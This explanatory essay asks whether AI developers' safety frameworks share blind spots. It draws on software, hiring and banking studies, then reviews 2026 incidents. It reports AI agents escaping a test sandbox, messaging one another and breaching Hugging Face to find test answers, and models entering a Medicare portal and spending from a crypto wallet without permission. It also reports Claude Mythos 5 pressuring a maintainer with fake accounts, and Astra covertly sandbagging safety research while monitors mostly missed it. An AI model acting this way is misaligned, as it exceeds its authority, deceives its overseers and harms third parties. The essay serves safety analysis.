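*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such failures are independent. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests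 and compared the results with a reference program's.

The individual programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two of those tests.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Students at different universities made the same errors. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and did not blame the specification. Supporters of multi-version programming criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson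 Experiment* that some of the criticisms misdescribed their work.

AI programmers show the same pattern. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. It found 429 joint failures, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The paper traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Even so, combining three versions by majority vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

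Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve AI models on 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but less than 30% when all five came from the same model. Changing the programming language or the wording of the instructions mattered much less than changing the model.

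These experiments suggest two ways companies could miss the same danger. They may start from the same document, such as the European code or METR's example framework, and inherit its gaps. Or they may work separately and all overlook the dangers that are hardest to foresee.

The comparison with software is imperfect. Knight and Leveson could find errors by comparing programs with a reference version, whereas nobody has a complete list of AI dangers. Majority voting also works only if most versions are right, but a single company that notices a danger may be able to alert all the others.

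### When a better method makes the group worse off

A shared method can harm a group even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Two firms hire one candidate each, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates using its own staff or an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking.

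Suppose A is the best candidate, B is second and C is third, but the algorithm wrongly ranks C above B. If both firms use it, they hire A and C. If the second firm had relied on its own staff instead, it might have hired B. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it. If the algorithm were accurate enough, this problem would disappear.

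How much harm a shared method does depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper bound on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. AI companies don't compete over dangers the way firms compete over candidates, but they could face a similar conflict between individual and collective interests. Each company might improve its own framework by adopting a common threat model, while the industry loses the independent judgements that could have exposed errors in that model.

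### What banks shared before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, many banks measured risk in the same way, mainly using value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a bank should not exceed on, say, 99 days out of 100. JP Morgan adopted it early and had published its method by 1996 (Haldane, 2009, *Why banks failed the stress test*). In 2001 international regulators proposed letting banks use such models to calculate how much capital they needed. *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) warned that the proposal would encourage banks to use similar models and react similarly in a crisis.

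*The Turner Review*, published after the crisis, described much the same problem. It said that value at risk indicated low risk in spring 2007, when the financial system was extremely fragile. The models treated each bank's actions as independent of other banks', so they left out the possibility that many banks would sell at once. *Model Risk of Risk Models* found that different risk models tend to give similar readings in calm periods and diverge during a crisis, so agreement between models would have been little reassurance.

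Haldane and May (2011), in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems*, use a toy model to show how uniformity can make each bank safer but the whole system more fragile. In a case with two banks and two unrelated types of asset, each type has a 1% chance of a collapse that would ruin a bank holding nothing else. If each bank holds a different type, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If both banks split their money equally between the two types, Haldane and May's formula gives each a 0.02% chance of failing. Each bank is then 50 times safer, but identical banks always fail together, so the chance that both fail doubles to 0.02%.

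The comparison with AI companies fails in three ways:

- Banks' shared models helped to create the danger. When prices fell, the models led banks to sell, which pushed prices down further. AI companies that overlook the same danger don't usually make it more likely by overlooking it together.
- Banks had a reason to fail together, since governments are more likely to rescue them if many are in trouble at once, as VoxEU's *Regulators should encourage more diversity in the financial system* points out. AI companies have no comparable history of rescues.
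- An economy can usually survive the failure of one bank, so the main concern is that many will fail together. With AI, one company's mistake might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The last difference matters most, because it can make uniformity safer than variety.

### Five companies and one danger

Suppose five companies each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If the misses are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03% (0.2⁵), but the chance that at least one does is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If the companies share one threat model, they either all miss the danger or all notice it, so both chances are 20%.

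| How companies miss the danger | All five miss it | At least one misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 20% each | 0.03% | 67% |
| Always together, 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Partly together, 20% each | 10% | 50% |
| Always together, with a standard that halves the risk to 10% | 10% | 10% |

Variety is much safer if one company that notices the danger can warn the others (the first column of percentages), but uniformity is safer if one careless company is enough to cause a disaster (the second column).

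A common standard might also be better than what most companies would write alone. If it cuts the chance of a miss from 20% to 10%, the chance that at least one company misses the danger falls from 67% to 10%. But the chance that all five miss it rises from 0.03% to 10%. The standard would need a miss rate of about 0.03% to match five independent searches on that measure.

The programming experiments suggest that real companies are unlikely to be fully independent. The "partly together" row assumes a 10% chance that the danger falls in a blind spot all five share, and separate mistakes raise each company's chance of missing it to 20%. A standard that halves each company's risk would then leave the chance that all five miss the danger at about 10%, but cut the chance that at least one misses it from 50% to 10%. If companies already think alike, a standard therefore removes less variety than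 it seems to.

The benefit of variety also depends on whether companies listen to warnings. Suppose companies miss the danger independently of one another, and each company that notices it has a 50% chance of persuading all the others to act. The chance that some company stays unprotected then falls from 67% to about 7%, slightly below the 10% under a common standard. If each warning has only a 10% chance of success, the chance is about 47%, and the common standard is much better.

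### What the common list may leave out

Researchers have described at least four dangers that the usual list omits or covers thinly:

- **Interacting AI systems:** Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how AI systems can fail to coordinate, come into conflict or collude. Tests of one model at a time can miss such problems.
- **Gradual loss of human influence:** Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over their roles, even if no AI system ever seizes control. Bengio and colleagues discuss risks to human autonomy separately from loss of control.
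- **Concentration of power:** Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that a small group could use AI to seize power because it would need fewer people to cooperate. The European code mentions concentration of power as something companies might consider, but not among its four compulsory risks.
- **Harmful tendencies:** Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, distinguish between what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Most thresholds measure ability, though some companies' work on loss of control also considers how a model behaves.

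Concentration of power is an especially awkward danger for companies to assess because the people who could misuse AI to gain power might include their own leaders. Most threat models instead describe outsiders who misuse a model or a model that escapes control.

Developers have good reasons to keep the list short. A threshold is useful only if a company can tell when a model has reached it, and there is no agreed test for a gradual loss of human influence. If Larkspur has 50 testers, it may prevent more harm by concentrating them on biology and cyberattacks than by spreading them over 20 subjects. OpenAI and xAI both list manipulation without publishing a threshold for it, so listing a danger does not guarantee much protection. Governments may also be better able than a single developer to deal with concentration of power, or with interactions between different companies' models.

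These are better reasons for not setting a threshold than for not looking for a danger at all. OpenAI tracks a danger only if evaluations can measure it, and this requirement tends to exclude the dangers researchers understand least. If every company adopted it, they would all tend to exclude the same ones. OpenAI's list of research categories is a useful compromise because it lets the company study a danger before it knows enough to set a threshold.

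### Looking for what everyone missed

Open-ended testing gives people time with a model without telling them which danger to look for. Larkspur could connect Heron to its usual tools, ask a team to explore for two weeks, and have them report anything surprising. Larkspur would then have to update its threat model with the findings, or its next round of formal tests would miss the same problem. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitment to this step. All twelve companies scored 10% or less both for using red-teaming results to update their threat models and for finding unknown risks in general.

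Meta's 2025 framework, which came closest, provided for workshops on new threats but did not specify how often to hold them. Stelling and colleagues also criticised it for adding a danger only once a model could enable a threat scenario from start to finish, by which point Meta might have missed earlier signs. Other companies had simpler ways to hear about problems. Nvidia interviewed its engineers about early signs of risk, and xAI said it might survey employees about future developments.

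Exploring one model won't reveal every danger. Two weeks of exploring Heron could reveal that it tends to deceive users, but probably not that humans could slowly lose influence across the economy. To anticipate that kind of danger, companies need threat models from outsiders with different expertise, such as economists, historians or specialists in how institutions fail.

Outsiders are most useful if they don't begin with the company's own list. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that compared two independent sets of requirements before anyone wrote the programs. In another project, one person wrote the specification in three different specification languages, so the versions differed in form but reflected the same thinking. Larkspur would repeat that mistake if it asked three consultants to rewrite its existing threat model. It would learn more by asking them to write their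 own and then comparing the results.

Outsiders also need to be free to publish what they find, or their warnings may never reach other companies. In the frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed, no company promised to let outside evaluators report without interference. Anthropic has since given the reviewers of its Risk Reports the right to publish criticisms, but those reviewers start from Anthropic's account of the risks.

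Companies could also deliberately search for overlooked dangers in different areas. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011) suggests that regulators should reward banks for diversifying differently from one another. Similarly, AI companies could keep common tests for known dangers while each spends part of its testing budget on a different subject that those tests don't cover. One might study interactions between AI agents while another studies concentration of power. If companies use AI models to help with the search, they should also use models from different developers, since Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from the same model shared more failures.

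This approach has drawbacks. Some searches would find nothing, and a company might choose an easy subject or neglect its share of the work. Someone would also have to look across all the frameworks for dangers that none of them covers. The European Union's AI Office could do this for companies that have signed the code, because it can see the unredacted versions. It could then tell every developer which danger was missing without revealing what any one company had written.

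## Whether the frameworks anticipated the AI incidents of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers disclosed several cases in which AI models misbehaved or showed dangerous abilities. The frameworks in force at the time mentioned most of these dangers in some form. But only one of them, the ability of OpenAI's Astra model to carry out cyberattacks, is known to have triggered a threshold.

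| Case | In a framework beforehand | Threshold triggered | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra's hacking ability (August) | Yes | OpenAI's Critical level | OpenAI paused some work and added safeguards |
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face (July) | Partly | None | OpenAI paused some training and extended its monitoring |
| OpenAI model's entry into an Australian Medicare portal (June) | Partly | None | OpenAI apologised and Australia reviewed its rules |
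| Claude Mythos 5's conduct in a British test (July) | Partly | None known | The testers and Anthropic published analyses |
| Astra's covert poor work on safety research (November) | Partly | None | OpenAI published its findings |
| Agents' influence on one another during the Hugging Face breach (July) | Not as a main category | None | OpenAI began building training to make models distrust unauthorised instructions |

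### Astra

OpenAI's frameworks have covered cyberattacks since the first one in December 2023, and version 2 describes the abilities that make a model Critical. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out these abilities in its Astra model, and announced this the next day. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow the release.

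Astra got a perfect score on a public test of hacking ability, but the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed software flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

This is close to how a framework is supposed to work. The company had described the danger years earlier, had ways to test for it, and changed its plans within about a day of an uncertain result.

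The threshold doesn't explain the whole slowdown. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach, which it had disclosed only 16 days before the Astra finding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that OpenAI was slowing down because its unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment" (quoted by thezvi). Outsiders can't tell how much OpenAI would have slowed down for the threshold alone. On 28 August, four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical, OpenAI restarted a large training run it had held back.

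### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

The Hugging Face breach happened while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got online, left one another messages, and broke into OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's, largely to find answers to the test. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release.

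Version 2 of OpenAI's framework had described much of this danger. OpenAI warned in the entry on High cyber capability that a model able to bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments) and monitoring could compromise its control of every other risk. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the breach, had already reached High. But the framework required safeguards against a High model's own misbehaviour only for "large-scale internal deployment", and did not specify whether a round of tests counted as such deployment.

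OpenAI had not been running its monitors on these tests. It later found that its newer monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One internal team had noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, about six weeks before the breach, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. A longer list of dangers would not have fixed this communication failure. OpenAI has since clarified its rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

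The Australian case took longer to come to light. A research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told the responsible agency, Services Australia, 12 weeks later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used emails and texts to report delays on the government's side too.

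The breach was far below the framework's definition of severe harm, but it was a useful warning because a more capable model with the same tendency could do much more damage. In November, Australia accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One recommendation was to consider mandatory, time-limited reporting that would include misaligned behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

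By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving models, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes one model that spent cryptocurrency from a wallet its testers had not given it. Another downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission, although it had repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The automated grader scoring this model's work did not consistently treat the behaviour as a problem. Yoshua Bengio has argued that such graders can make misbehaviour more common, because a model that cheats unnoticed still earns its reward.

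OpenAI had to create a new procedure for publishing these cases. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced it on 16 September, along with the first six reports. Developers' safety frameworks had grown more alike over the previous three years, but until then neither OpenAI nor the wider industry had a standard for reporting misalignment found in training, testing or use, as the company acknowledged to SiliconANGLE.

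### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute ran a cyber test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. Its October account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, reports that in replays of the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful.

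For most of that month, Anthropic's policy was version 3.4, which has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings applies to systems that people have trusted with heavy responsibilities and sensitive access. A model taking a test has neither, so the conduct probably did not meet the definition. Anthropic's compliance framework covers cyber offence, loss of control and manipulation, and this case had elements of all three. A company that tests for each danger separately could miss a model that combines them.

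Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" and published its own assessment. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models detecting the test.

### Covert poor work and agents that influence one another

In November OpenAI reported that Astra had done worse work on some safety research without telling the staff who assigned it, and that the company's monitors had mostly missed this. OpenAI linked the worse work to the model's ethical doubts. It also said that openly refusing many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, would arguably have been right.

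Two of Version 2's research categories are close to this behaviour, sandbagging and undermining safeguards (which includes deception and sabotage). OpenAI defines both by a model's "ability and propensity", so it had considered what models tend to do as well as what they can do. If a model has reached High or Critical for another danger, OpenAI must also show that its safeguards can withstand any tendency of the model to undermine them. But neither category has a level at which the company must slow down or stop.

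Anthropic had come closer to describing the danger. Its policy covers the risk of a model interfering with the safety testing of its successors, and doing safety research badly is a milder version of that. Anthropic had described a danger that first became public at another company, which is some evidence that differences between threat models are useful, though they would be more useful if companies acted on the risks that others list.

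In the Hugging Face breach, agents also influenced one another, a danger that the frameworks barely mention. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted permission. Some agents refused to join in, but the influence was strong enough that a company can't rely on testing each agent alone to predict how a group will behave. None of the main categories in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta is about this danger, although researchers had warned of such risks in 2025.

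### What the misses have in common

Most thresholds describe a model's capabilities, but most of the incidents the frameworks failed to anticipate involved a model's tendencies. For example, the lowest loss-of-control tier in OpenAI's compliance framework includes a model that "may subtly underperform when instructed", but Astra underperformed without being instructed to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out in April 2025 that only the cyber category triggered safeguards against a misaligned model.

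To see why tendencies matter, suppose an invented company, Larkspur, has a model called Heron that can break into other companies' servers and tries to on 1 in 10,000 tasks. If Larkspur runs 50,000 tasks a day, it should expect five attempts daily. If better training makes Heron a hundred times less likely to try, Larkspur should expect one attempt every 20 days. Heron's ability is the same in both cases, so a threshold based only on ability would not distinguish between them.

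Thresholds for tendencies would be hard to write, because a model's behaviour depends so much on the setting it runs in. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack the systems around it could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Larkspur would therefore have to specify the setting as well as the acceptable rate of the behaviour.

Companies may also test mainly for the most recent failure. After the breach, OpenAI tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Two months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had covertly done poor work, which this test was not designed to find. New kinds of use can also reveal new problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*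 (2026) says the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had not captured.

The tests were another source of danger. Under version 2, OpenAI tests models that almost never refuse on safety grounds, since a determined attacker might get past a model's usual refusals. This makes the results more realistic, but it also gives a capable model hacking tasks with fewer restraints. The Hugging Face breach and the British incident both happened during tests with reduced safeguards.

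Anthropic's models had escaped a test environment too. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*, the two companies put much of the blame on small operational mistakes that allowed online access, and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another.

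Two companies and a government institute ran tests that created risks, but the frameworks treat tests mainly as a way to measure risk. This is the closest these cases come to a common-mode failure. Drawing out a model's full abilities is necessary for finding dangerous models, and it is one of the shared elements that METR looks for in frameworks.

### How much a few disclosed cases can prove

Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, partly because it set up a page to publish them. The lack of disclosed cases from other developers is therefore weak evidence that they had fewer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. Nobody can turn these numbers into a rate or use them to rank companies without knowing how many tasks agents completed normally.

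The cases also can't show how often frameworks succeed. If Larkspur's classifiers stop someone from planning a biological attack, there may be no incident to report. None of the 2026 cases discussed here involved biological weapons, the danger companies most agree on. That could mean the safeguards work, or that few people tried.

None of the incidents caused harm on the scale that the frameworks are meant to prevent, so they don't show that the frameworks failed at their main purpose. They are better evidence of how well the frameworks provide early warning. After a breach, though, it is easy to find a sentence that seems to have predicted it, which makes the frameworks look more prescient than they were. A stricter test is whether the sentence led a company to act before anything went wrong. Of these cases, only the one involving Astra's hacking ability clearly passes.

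### METR's pilot and the speed of correction

In February and March 2026, several months before the Hugging Face breach, the outside evaluator METR studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and private information about how it used and monitored them.

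METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. Ability thresholds mostly cover the means. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months.

The assessment period ended on 16 March, eight weeks before OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message. The breach did not fit METR's definition exactly, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. However, the company did not know that the agents were working together or what they were doing. METR's method had therefore allowed it to identify the right kind of danger in advance, but this did not lead OpenAI to monitor the tests where the breach began.

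The pilot was less independent than a formal audit. The companies could not veto the public report, but they could redact their own information or withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR acknowledged that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. METR needs good relations with the companies to keep its access.

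Outside scrutiny has continued since then. METR's *Updates* describes two three-week exercises in which METR staff attacked companies' systems for monitoring agents. The first was at Anthropic in March, and the second, at OpenAI in October, included a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research. Both found new weaknesses. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR tentatively planned to repeat its four-company assessment in late 2026.

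Companies have corrected their practices faster than their frameworks. Within a month of disclosing its part in the breach, OpenAI required monitoring for reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also said it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework" and promised to revise the document. In early December, version 2, published nearly 20 months earlier, was still in force and still listed sandbagging and undermining safeguards as research categories.
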